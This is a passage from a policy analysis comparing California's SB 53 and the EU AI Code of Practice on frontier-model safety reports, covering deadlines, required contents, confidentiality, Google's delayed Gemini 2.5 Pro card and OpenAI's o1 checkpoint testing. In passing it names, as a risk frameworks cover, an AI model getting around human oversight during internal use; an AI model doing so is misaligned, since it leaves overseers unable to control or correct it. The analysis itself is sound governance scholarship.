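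Some concessions did not give the opponents what they had asked for. The Chamber of Commerce had criticised the bill for depending on a company's size, but the Legislature made it depend even more on size by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Legislature also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers unprotected. The Chamber had objected to calling contractors "employees" but had suggested a different term that would have protected both groups.

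### The European drafts

Judging by the dates, the complaints had much less chance to influence the rules in Europe. The AI Act, including its duties to evaluate models and mitigate systemic risks, became law in the summer of 2024. The independent experts who wrote the code published their first draft in November 2024, and it called for a safety framework from each company and a safety report for each model. A second draft followed in December and a third on 11 March 2025, two weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

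Only the last round of drafting, from March to 10 July, overlapped with the dispute. The basic duty to the regulator did not change, as both the third draft and the final text require signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. Under the third draft, signatories were also to publish information about systemic risks where this was necessary to assess or mitigate them. The final text keeps that condition but calls only for summarised versions of the framework and the Model Report.

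The code's drafters did not strengthen the public's claim to a report, as they probably would have if they had been reacting to late and thin system cards. The code follows the design of the AI Act, which directs its disclosures about risk mitigation mainly to governments and to companies that build on the models, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out. Google's critics were complaining about what the public could read, which was never the code's main purpose.

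### What the record supports about cause

The UK lawmakers' letter of 29 August, the dispute's best-known document, cannot have led to the main duties in either set of rules, because it came seven weeks after both the final code and the expansion of SB 53. It preceded California's September amendments, but most of those weakened the bill.

The complaints may have influenced one sentence in SB 53, the Legislature's finding that some developers report inconsistently or too little. The finding is in the law Newsom signed, but not in the list of findings that the committee printed in July, which mentions only that developers had already committed to releasing the results of their risk assessments. So the Legislature added it between July and September. By then Google's delay was well known and xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. But the finding names neither company, and the low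 scores in the Transparency Index would support it just as well.

The deadline is the other provision that the complaints may have shaped. SB 1047 had no equivalent, the White House and Seoul pledges set no date, and the working group did not propose one, so the requirement to publish by the day of deployment was new in July 2025. It fits the complaint about Google, but it also fits what Anthropic was already doing and had just proposed for everyone. Legislators and their staff may have had Gemini in mind when they wrote it, but they left no statement saying so, and the penalties they first attached to late publication suggest that lateness was not their main concern.

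## When a report is due

Google and its critics spent much of 2025 arguing over whether an "experimental" release counted as a release. Under both sets of rules, the label a company chooses doesn't affect whether a report is due. California requires a report when a company deploys a model, and the EU requires one when a company places a model on the market. These events are much the same for an ordinary public launch, but they differ more for partner access, later versions and models that never leave the company.

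### Deploying a model in California

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law has no grace period or procedure for requesting more time.

Deploying a model means giving a third party access to it "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", even if there is only one user and nobody pays. The one exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Without this exception, a developer that sent a model to an outside laboratory for safety testing would have to publish its report before the testing began. But the law does not define "primary purpose", and almost every release produces feedback that helps the developer improve the model,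 so a company could try to pass off quite a wide release as evaluation.

The law does not define "substantially modified" either. Each large developer sets its own standard, much as it does for danger thresholds. It must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, and it must then follow that standard.

A company can also change its definition of "substantially modified", and then has 30 days to publish the revised framework and justify any material change. On a literal reading, it could loosen the definition, release an update without a report and publish its justification a month later. Smaller developers don't need a framework, so a court might have to decide what the phrase means for them.

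### Placing a model on the EU market

Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. Under the AI Act, a company does this when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples, including offering the model through a website chatbot, a phone app, a download or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Copying a model onto a single customer's computers also counts. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

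The code lets a signatory deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the company's justification for accepting the model's risks and any information about how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The detailed test results can follow later. But the code also requires a signatory to complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, so the extra three weeks are only for writing up the tests.

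The AI Office should know about a model well before its release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations, and the Commission expects companies to estimate the figure before the main training run starts. A signatory must approve its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the release. SB 53 requires no such advance notice.

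These European deadlines all apply to what signatories send the AI Office. The code does not always require a public summary of a Model Report, and it sets no date for publishing one. A signatory could therefore meet every deadline without publishing a summary by the day it releases the model.

### When a report needs updating

In California, a developer must publish a new transparency report for an existing model only when it deploys a substantially modified version. If someone discovers after the release that a model is more dangerous than its report suggested, the law doesn't explicitly require the developer to revise the report. The law's ban on misleading statements should at least discourage the developer from repeating the old claim.

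The developer must also report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to Kodama and Chen.

Measure 7.6 of the EU code requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. Further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer could do this. Even if the company has not changed the model, it may have to update the report after a serious incident involving a similar model, or if a better testing method shows that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

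A company that deliberately changes a model must update its report and complete a new full risk assessment before it releases the change. When something else prompts the update, the company has "a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office must receive the updated report within five business days of the company's final approval, although the 15-day delay is available for updates too.

A signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this in three situations:

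- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
- the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

Because of the first exception, the six-month rule matters little for a model that its developer does not change. It is more useful for catching a series of small changes, none large enough to require an update by itself.

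### The Gemini 2.5 Pro calendar

Neither set of rules covered Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The dates are still a good test of the rules, assuming that both sets were in force, that the model was large enough for SB 53, and that Google released it in the EU on the same day. The European column below also assumes that the AI Office received only what Google published.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | California | EU |
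|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the "experimental" model | Report due; breach begins | Full or interim report due |
| 15 April | Nothing | Breach continues | Last day for a delayed full report |
| 16 April | Published its first card, without threshold results | Breach continues | Full report overdue |
| 28 April | Published the expanded card | Breach ends, at least in part | Full report still overdue if the card falls short of the code |
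| May and 5 June | Released two more versions | New report due for each substantial modification | Update due before each release if the change is material |
| 17 June | Made the model generally available and published the technical report | No new deadline if the model is unchanged | No new deadline if the model is unchanged |

Google would have broken the Californian rule on 25 March. Its best defence would have been the exception for evaluation, since it said it was collecting feedback from a limited release. That defence would have been hard to sustain once Google opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users.

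The first card, published 22 days after the release, would not have ended the breach because it lacked the required results on catastrophic risk. Google published those in the expanded card, 34 days after the release. It did not describe the outside evaluators' role in detail until 17 June, so on that point the breach may have lasted 84 days.

Under the EU code, Google would also have been in breach on 25 March unless it had filed an interim report. If it had filed one and the AI Office had accepted that it was acting in good faith, the 15 business days would have run out on Tuesday 15 April. Google published its first card the next day, and that card had far too little detail to serve as a Model Report anyway.

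But Google could also have met the code's deadline by sending the AI Office a complete report in confidence on 25 March, while still making the public wait as long as it did. Anyone could have spotted the Californian breach by checking the dates, but only Google and the AI Office would have known whether Google had also breached the European code.

Google treated 17 June, the day of general availability, as the date that mattered. That date would not have mattered under either rule, because Google had told developers that the final version was the same as the 5 June preview. The May and 5 June releases would have mattered more. If the changes in the June preview were material, the code would have required an updated assessment before its release, but the technical report appeared 12 days after the preview.

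### Previews and selected partners

A public preview is therefore usually a release under both rules. The UK lawmakers asked Google to accept a similar position in August 2025. The European definition is harder to dispute. The AI Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping, but only until the company places them on the market, and a free preview can count as doing so.

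California's exception could cover a genuine trial, such as one in which a few hundred researchers agree to look for faults and report them. A preview that companies pay for and build into their products would be much harder to describe as a trial.

The rule is less clear for releases to selected partners. Under SB 53, a bank that receives a model early to build a customer service tool is a third party using it, so the developer must publish a report even though almost nobody else can try the model. A security firm that attacks the model to find its weaknesses is evaluating it, and no report is due. If the same firm uses the model to find security flaws in its own software and sends the developer comments, it is doing both, and whether a report is due depends on which purpose is primary. The developer makes that judgement first, and nobody outside the programme can object if it is secret.

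One customer is also enough under the EU rules, provided that customer is in the EU. A developer that gave a model only to American partners would not have placed it on the EU market unless one of them built it into a product sold there. In that case the Commission would normally hold the developer responsible. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution, the partner takes on the duties instead. SB 53's definition of deployment has no geographical limit.

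### New versions under an old name

The Commission identifies a model by its main training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities. It treats everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. A company therefore places each model on the market only once, and Measure 7.6 applies to all later versions, including those with a new name and their own marketing. A product from a new training run is a new model and needs a new Model Report, even if it keeps the old name.

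In California, when a new report is due depends on how the company itself defines a substantial modification. The trigger could be broad. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for both sets of rules, an imaginary developer repeats the full risk assessment whenever the model's capabilities, tendencies, configuration or access to tools change materially. But a real company that counted only further training could connect an existing model to a web browser, or let it run for much longer on each task, without having to publish a new transparency report. The EU code names both kinds of change as possible grounds for an update.

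A customer's changes to a model rarely trigger a report in the EU. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that level.

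### Models used only inside the company

Developers usually start using a new model internally before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes periods of internal use lasting weeks or months. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, which the company made available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

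SB 53 does not require a transparency report while a model is used only inside the company, however capable the model is, because no third party has access to it. But a large developer must send OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling OES in writing, and the law does not require OES's agreement. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where companies can file the summaries.

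OES must allow only staff with a specific need to know to see these confidential summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 OES must also send the Legislature an annual report, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes that report as covering critical safety incidents, with no mention of the internal-use summaries.

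SB 53 requires companies to summarise their risk assessments but does not specify when they must do them. That depends on each company's framework, which must describe how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with SB 53, applies its risk assessment to models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. SB 53 gives that risk as one example of the dangers of internal use. Another danger would be an employee misusing an unreleased model, which OpenAI's wording does not clearly cover.

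The law also doesn't define "internal use". Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) pointed this out and suggested that the phrase might refer to updates or modifications of a model. That seems unlikely, because the law's provisions on models circumventing oversight make more sense if internal use means the company using its own model. It is less clear whether a contractor or a sister company counts as internal or as a third party.

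Under quarterly reporting, a developer can also use a model internally for six weeks between two summaries, so OES might first hear of a model like Mythos Preview from the public announcement. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. METR's example framework has lighter tests at several earlier points, including before new teams get access to a model and before the model runs significant internal operations.

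Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that uses a model internally has placed it on the EU market if the model is used in processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company would probably owe a Model Report if it used an unreleased model to screen European job applicants, but probably not if it used the model only to help design its next one. Maheshwari and colleagues, however, cite the automation of AI research as a reason for regular reporting. Signatories must run lighter tests throughout development, but under the code a Model Report is not due until the model is on the market.

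### The argument against release deadlines

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that disclosure should not depend on a model's release. He accepts that tying disclosure to release is convenient, since companies already test models and write system cards at that point. But companies are usually in a great hurry to release, and anything that could delay a launch has to be finished on time, even if quality suffers. He expects this to lead to rushed reports and a poor use of safety researchers' time.

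Greenblatt also objects that most of the danger probably comes from internal use. By the time a company releases a model, its staff have usually been using it for a while, and someone could already have stolen it. He worries that tying the reporting deadline to release encourages people to think of release as the dangerous moment, and that even those who know better will start to act as if it were. Such a deadline also makes it awkward to demand information about unreleased models. That would matter most if a company's internal models were far ahead of its public ones, because of secrecy or because AI had begun to speed up AI research.

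Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports. Failing that, he would make each report due within a fixed period after a model's release, such as a month. He would also require the next quarterly report to cover any unreleased model that a company had used internally for longer than a set time and that was clearly more capable than anything it had released. To reduce the burden on companies, this rule could apply only above a certain level of capability, and companies could wait a few months before disclosing.

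He does not want reports to be due when internal use begins, because that would make the rush worse and companies would resist disclosing unreleased models. Under his approach, a report may arrive after the model it describes has become dangerous. Regulators would in effect be relying on the last model's results as evidence about the next one. He thinks this is acceptable while progress is fairly slow and steady, provided a company's safeguards are strong enough for any model it might train in the next several months. If progress became much faster, reports would have to be more frequent.

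Parts of both sets of rules resemble Greenblatt's alternatives. California's summaries for OES are quarterly, but they are confidential, and he was writing about transparency. The EU's 15-day extension gives companies time to write up their results properly, and its six-month cycle does not depend on a new release. Neither set of rules requires a company to tell the public about a powerful model that it is keeping to itself.

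There are also good reasons to keep the release deadline. People need to know about a model's dangers when they start using it, or when others can start using it against them, and Google's warning about Gemini's hacking abilities came a month too late. A company is most willing to finish a report when it cannot launch without one. Anthropic, which had proposed the same deadline, also wanted developers to update their cards when they substantially modify a model.

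The Gemini dispute showed that a release deadline is also easy to check, because the release date and the report's publication date are both public. Under Greenblatt's one-month alternative, Google's first card would have been on time. The threshold results would have been three days late, and critics would have had to read the card closely to notice that they were missing.

A release deadline can lead to rushed work, but a company that needs another week to write its report can release the model a week later. Greenblatt's point about internal use is harder to answer, because a release deadline doesn't apply to a model that a company uses internally but never releases.

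## What the report must say and who may read it

Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained no results on dangerous abilities, so it would have been of little use even if Google had published it on release day. California and the EU both regulate what a report must contain, but in nearly opposite ways. California's transparency report is public and can be very short. The EU's Model Report must be long and detailed, but a company has to give the full version only to the AI Office.

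### California's transparency report

In section 22757.12(c) of SB 53, the California Legislature requires every frontier developer to publish seven basic facts about a new model on its website:

- the address of the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
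- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A typical launch announcement would cover most of this list. Only the last item comes close to discussing danger, since a company might mention there that it forbids work on weapons.

A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of the model's catastrophic risks under its safety framework, the results of those assessments, how far third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

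The law does not define "summary" or set a minimum length. A developer does not have to give scores, describe its methods, compare the model with human experts or explain what its tests might have missed. It has to summarise only the assessments it made under its own framework, so the report can leave out any subject the framework does not require it to test. The law encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures, but does not require them to.

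One reasonable argument for requiring so little is that testing methods change quickly, and a statute that prescribed particular measurements might soon have forced companies to report figures that nobody found useful. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued for a minimum set of "flexible, lightweight requirements" that could change as companies agreed on better practices. The drawback is that two developers can both comply with reports that readers cannot compare.

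A developer that uses its system card as the transparency report does not have to label the four summaries or put them in one place, so anyone checking for them may have to search the whole card. The law mainly prevents companies that already publish detailed cards from stopping. It does not require companies whose cards have little detail to add more, as long as they cover the four subjects.

The strongest check on the content is the ban on materially false or misleading statements. It covers anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk, including in a system card, and anything a large developer says about whether it follows its framework. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban discourages lying but may also make a company's lawyers wary of detail, because every additional claim could turn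 out to be wrong.

### Redactions in California

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to comply with another law or to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, US national security or public safety. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving away the secret, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a company that tested its model's knowledge of a particular virus could black out the virus's name and note that it did so for public safety.

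The redaction rules are easy to avoid because they apply only when a developer removes something from a document. A developer that writes a two-sentence summary can leave out the virus, the score and the method without telling readers that anything is missing. The duty to explain redactions therefore falls mostly on companies that choose to write longer reports.

Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 does not entitle the Attorney General to request the unredacted version. The Attorney General could presumably still obtain it in a lawsuit, which is probably why the developer has to keep it.

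The rules are stricter still for the confidential summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to OES. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. That clause does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether OES may share them even with other parts of the state government.

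### The EU's Model Report

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Model Report to a model card. The two cover similar subjects, but the Model Report goes much further, and a company writes it for a regulator. Samwald and colleagues set out its contents in Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the code.

Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe the model's architecture, training and abilities, how people use it, and which versions it is releasing. The company must also explain how it intends the model to behave, including how the model should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The report must include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything.

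Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, state what safety margin it left, and describe how it decided to go ahead. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This list, which has no equivalent in SB 53, could help a regulator decide what to watch for after the release.

Measure 7.3, by far the longest, requires the company to provide all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, along with samples of the model's answers. For each test, the company must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, how it brought out the model's full ability, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human performance. It must also estimate how likely and how severe each kind of harm is, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the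 model at its full ability.

The same measure requires the company to describe the safeguards, their limitations, and the attackers its security is supposed to stop. The company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, within the limits of existing confidentiality agreements. Measure 7.5 concerns changes that could affect risks more widely, such as a newly found design that makes training much more efficient, or a new model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow.

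The company must give the AI Office all of this unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Smaller companies may go into less detail. The AI Office must treat what it receives as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act.

Signatories must keep further records, which the AI Office can request. Measure 10.1 requires a company to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards until at least ten years after the model's release. The company must also keep track of its "key decisions" in assessing and reducing risk.

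Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to documents still leaves the AI Office without a crucial kind of evidence. Companies decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she wrote that nobody requires them to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposed a public taxonomy that would reveal the choices without dictating them.

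This is somewhat overstated for companies that have signed the code. Measure 7.2 requires them to explain how they decided to proceed, and the AI Office can request their records of other key decisions. But the office has to know which records to request, and the public has no right to request them.

### The duty to publish in Europe

Measure 10.2 is the only part of the safety chapter that requires a company to publish its assessment of a model's risks. Signatories must publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

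The code does not define "necessary". A company could argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risks without the public's help. One could equally argue that it is nearly always necessary, because outside researchers catch mistakes and because hospitals and network operators need to know what a model can do to prepare for it.

The broader reading seems better. The signatories agreed to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and Measure 10.2 would be pointless if nobody ever had to publish anything. But each company first decides for itself whether it must publish, and the measure does not require it to announce or explain a decision not to. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code coherently.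 The taskforce would be a good place to agree on what the condition means.

A published summary of a Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the results of the risk assessment and of the safeguards. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike a Californian developer, it does not have to tell readers what kind of information it removed or why. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

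Measure 10.2 was controversial even before the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. On 4 July, after the Commission presented changes to the code, a group including the European Writers' Council, SaferAI and The Future Society wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner. The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes the changes as deleting the public transparency provisions. The coalition argued that making companies' risk-management documents public was fully in line with the AI Act, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025).

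Members of the European Parliament from several parties then complained to the Commission about the "last-minute removal of key areas" of the code, including public transparency, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*. They also objected that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the changes, while most AI providers had reportedly received the full final draft, in a passage Andrews quotes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

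"Removal" is too strong a word, because the text the Commission published includes Measure 10.2. The critics may have been reacting to an earlier wording, or thought that a duty with such a condition was hardly a duty. They were right that the code gives the public far less information than it gives the regulator.

California's report can partly fill the gap, since anyone in Europe can read it and large developers must publish it whether or not they think publication is necessary. But SB 53 does not cover a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. It also does not require companies to report on manipulation. In those cases, Measure 10.2 is the only provision in either set of rules that could require a company to publish its findings.

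### One test in three documents

To illustrate the difference, suppose a large developer that has also signed the EU code gives its new model 200 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The model answers 122 correctly, or 61%, while a group of virologists averages 48%. Under the company's framework, a score above 65% suggests that a model may have reached a danger threshold, so this model appears to be below it.

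The test has a known weakness, however, because the testers marked the model's 26 refusals as wrong answers. The model scored 70% on the 174 questions it answered, so the headline score might understate how capable it would be for someone who found a way around the refusals. An outside firm repeated part of the test.

| | California's transparency report | EU Model Report | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
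| How the test worked | A summary of the assessment | Tasks, methods, scoring and elicitation | Not required |
| Model's score, 61% | A summary of the result, with no figure required | Required | A high-level description of the overall result, with no figure required |
| Virologists' score, 48% | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Refusals marked as wrong | Not listed, but leaving them out could be misleading | Required, as part of the scoring | Not required |
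| Outside firm's work | The extent of its involvement | Its access and resources, why the company chose it, and its report if available | Not required |
| Safeguards | A summary of steps taken under the framework | A description of all of them, with their limitations | A high-level description |
| Who can read it | Anyone | The AI Office | Anyone, if the company has to publish it |

In California the company could write, "We assessed the model's biological capabilities under our framework, with some outside testing. It did not reach our threshold." That statement, plus a sentence on any other steps the company took, would probably meet the reporting requirement for this risk. A reader would not learn that the model had outscored the virologists, or that its score depended on how the testers treated refusals.

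The ban on misleading statements might still help. If the company knew that the refusals had kept the score below 65%, an unqualified statement that the model had not reached the threshold could be materially misleading. The company would reply that it had applied its usual scoring method in good faith. The Attorney General would also first have to find out about the refusals, which the published report would not reveal.

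The AI Office would see the problem much more easily. The Model Report would contain both scores and the scoring method, and the company must add any other information relevant to understanding its results. The company must also compare the model's risk with safeguards on to its risk at full ability, so it would have to address the refusals. The code also requires companies to give their testers enough money and support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower a score. An official who read the report carefully could then ask why the company had relied on the 61%.

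The European public might get the least information. A summary could state that the company judged the biological risk acceptable and had filters to block dangerous requests. If the company decided a summary was unnecessary, European readers would have only the Californian report.

### Arguments for keeping the details confidential

The most serious argument for confidentiality is that disclosure could help people misuse a model. A full account of a biology test could include the questions, the model's best answers and the prompts that got around its refusals, all of which might help someone make a weapon. California's trade groups made a similar point about publishing security practices in detail. A high score could also attract people with bad intentions to a model, though they could often find out what it can do by trying it.

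Publishing the questions can also spoil the test. A later model may score well because the questions and their answers were in its training data. The code lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that results are accurate.

Commercial secrecy matters more for the EU's Model Report than for California's report, because the Model Report contains much more that a competitor would want, such as the company's plans for the next six months and its discoveries about more efficient training. A company that had to publish these would probably describe them as vaguely as it could. The EU obtained a right to such detail partly by promising to keep it confidential, and companies seem unlikely to agree to the same contents for a public document.

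### Arguments for publishing them

People outside the company and the regulator can find mistakes that both have missed. Google's May 2025 model card gave two figures for the model's performance on the same set of AI research tasks, and they did not match. Any careful reader could notice this because Google had published both figures. In a confidential Model Report, only the AI Office's staff could spot the same mismatch.

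Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses leading companies' public documents to compare their existing commitments and practices with the safety measures in the code's third draft. Outsiders could not do the same with Model Reports unless the companies published them.

Companies that build products on a model have a more practical interest in disclosure. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, objected in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that some evaluations would go only to the authorities. Businesses need those results to work out where they can use a model safely and what further tests to run. Hugging Face also thought wider disclosure would help innovation and fair competition, whereas the companies that train the models tend to see disclosure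 as a commercial risk.

The California Legislature gave similar reasons. It found that public trust in AI would benefit from access to information about what frontier models can do, and that transparency can improve accountability and competition. SB 53 serves those aims only in part, because readers can't check a result that the developer summarizes in one sentence.

Both sides are partly right, but they are mostly talking about different information. In the invented example, the questions and the model's answers could be dangerous to publish. The two scores and the note about refusals would help an attacker very little, and an outside expert would need them to question the company's conclusion. Neither set of rules requires a company to publish them. The Legislature or the code's drafters could have required companies to publish scores, human comparisons and known weaknesses while keeping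 the test materials secret.

A company can also choose to publish more. The code lets a signatory deliver its Model Report to the AI Office through a public link, so the confidentiality is for the company's benefit and the company can waive it.

### What signatories have published

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the clearest published example of a European summary. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May as an explanation of how its practices fit the new laws, including SB 53 and the EU code. In the framework itself, OpenAI calls it the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework under the code.

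That summary covers the company's general policy, though, not a report on a particular model. OpenAI writes in the framework that it records its assessments in a Model Report, "referred to as 'Transparency Reports'" under the Californian law, and that it also publishes details in system cards. This wording treats the Model Report and the Transparency Report as one document. That works only if the company publishes everything the AI Office receives or writes a separate, shorter version for the public.

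OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published on 31 July 2026, describes the company's system cards and its two frameworks as part of its approach to European rules. It does not mention a separate summary of any Model Report. OpenAI may regard its system cards as those summaries, and a card that described the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards would probably satisfy Measure 10.2.

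Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", which could include the EU code. Measure 10.2 of the code does not prescribe a title for the summaries or create a public register of them, so a signatory can meet the duty with a document that never mentions the code. This makes it difficult to count how many signatories have met it.

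OpenAI's summary also shows how much a summary can leave out. It doesn't forecast when the company's models will reach higher risk tiers, which the code requires in the full framework. The code also requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation. The summary has tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but for manipulation OpenAI says only that its approach "remains exploratory". OpenAI may have given the AI Office both the forecast and the missing tiers, but the public cannot find out.

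## Which version of the model was tested

A report can be published on time with plenty of scores and still describe a model that nobody outside the company uses. Developers often keep training a model after the main safety tests. They may also test it with different safeguards, tools or settings from the ones users get. This problem caused an argument over OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, but Google's critics hardly mentioned it in 2025.

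### What "the model" can refer to

An AI model consists of many numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots, and these can differ in what they do well. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on tests of hacking or autonomy. A company that tests only one snapshot could happen to pick one that is weak in the dangerous skill being tested.

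Developers also make versions they never intend to release. Anthropic builds "helpful-only" versions, which don't get the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI has used the term "pre-mitigation" for research models that lack the safety training of its public models.

Even with the same weights, results depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) describes METR's tests of a checkpoint on long computer tasks. With simple supporting software, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the software slightly, for instance by letting o1 choose among six options at each step, and o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR thought around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such as o1 not using its tools correctly.

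The amount of computing power used per answer matters too. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more parallel computing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results from a multiple-choice test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. The difference did not affect the safeguards, because OpenAI was already treating the model as highly capable in biology. But if a company set its danger threshold at the experts' score, the same weights could fall above or below it depending on which setting the company tested.

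A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI notes in the same card that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores it published at launch.

### When a different version is the right one to test

Testing a version that users will never get is often good practice. A model that refuses to answer a question about a virus may still be able to answer it, so a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse, gives a better idea of what the model could do for someone who stole it or got around its safeguards. Testing early snapshots gives the company time to fix whatever the testers find.

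Anthropic used both kinds for Opus 4, along with the final release candidates, and generally repeated every test on every snapshot. In the internal report that its executives used to decide on safeguards, it gave the highest scores that any snapshot had achieved. This method is cautious because a worrying score from even one snapshot appears in the report. In the public card, Anthropic gave results for the final model unless it stated otherwise.

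A different version misleads when it makes the released one look safer than it is. If a company claims that a model is below a danger threshold, the tested version should be at least as capable as the released version. If the claim is that the safeguards work, the tested version should not have stronger safeguards than users will face. (Meta caused a similar problem outside safety testing in 2025, when it entered a chat-tuned variant of Llama 4 in a public leaderboard and released a different one.)

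In either case, readers need to know which version was tested, because they should react quite differently to a high score from a helpful-only model than to one from the public model.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published the same day, states that its results "pertain to the full family of o1 models" and that exact figures for the version in use "may vary slightly". OpenAI did not list the checkpoints it had tested.

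Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview, the version it replaced, on some tests of dangerous abilities. In college-level hacking competitions, for example, o1 solved 13% of the challenges and o1-preview solved 25%. An OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon explained that the company had run these tests on "an earlier checkpoint that does not follow instructions as well". Roon wrote that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

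In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi argued that a company should not check one model for dangerous abilities and release another. He wrote that he had asked OpenAI which results applied to the released version, and that two days later he had received no substantive reply.

On 19 December, OpenAI updated the card to explain that it had tested two checkpoints, a "near-final" one and the one released on 5 December. The tests of dangerous abilities used the near-final checkpoint, as did outside red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave. The tests of ordinary harmful content used the released version. Between the two checkpoints, OpenAI had improved how well o1 followed instructions and formats. It considered these improvements incremental and "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

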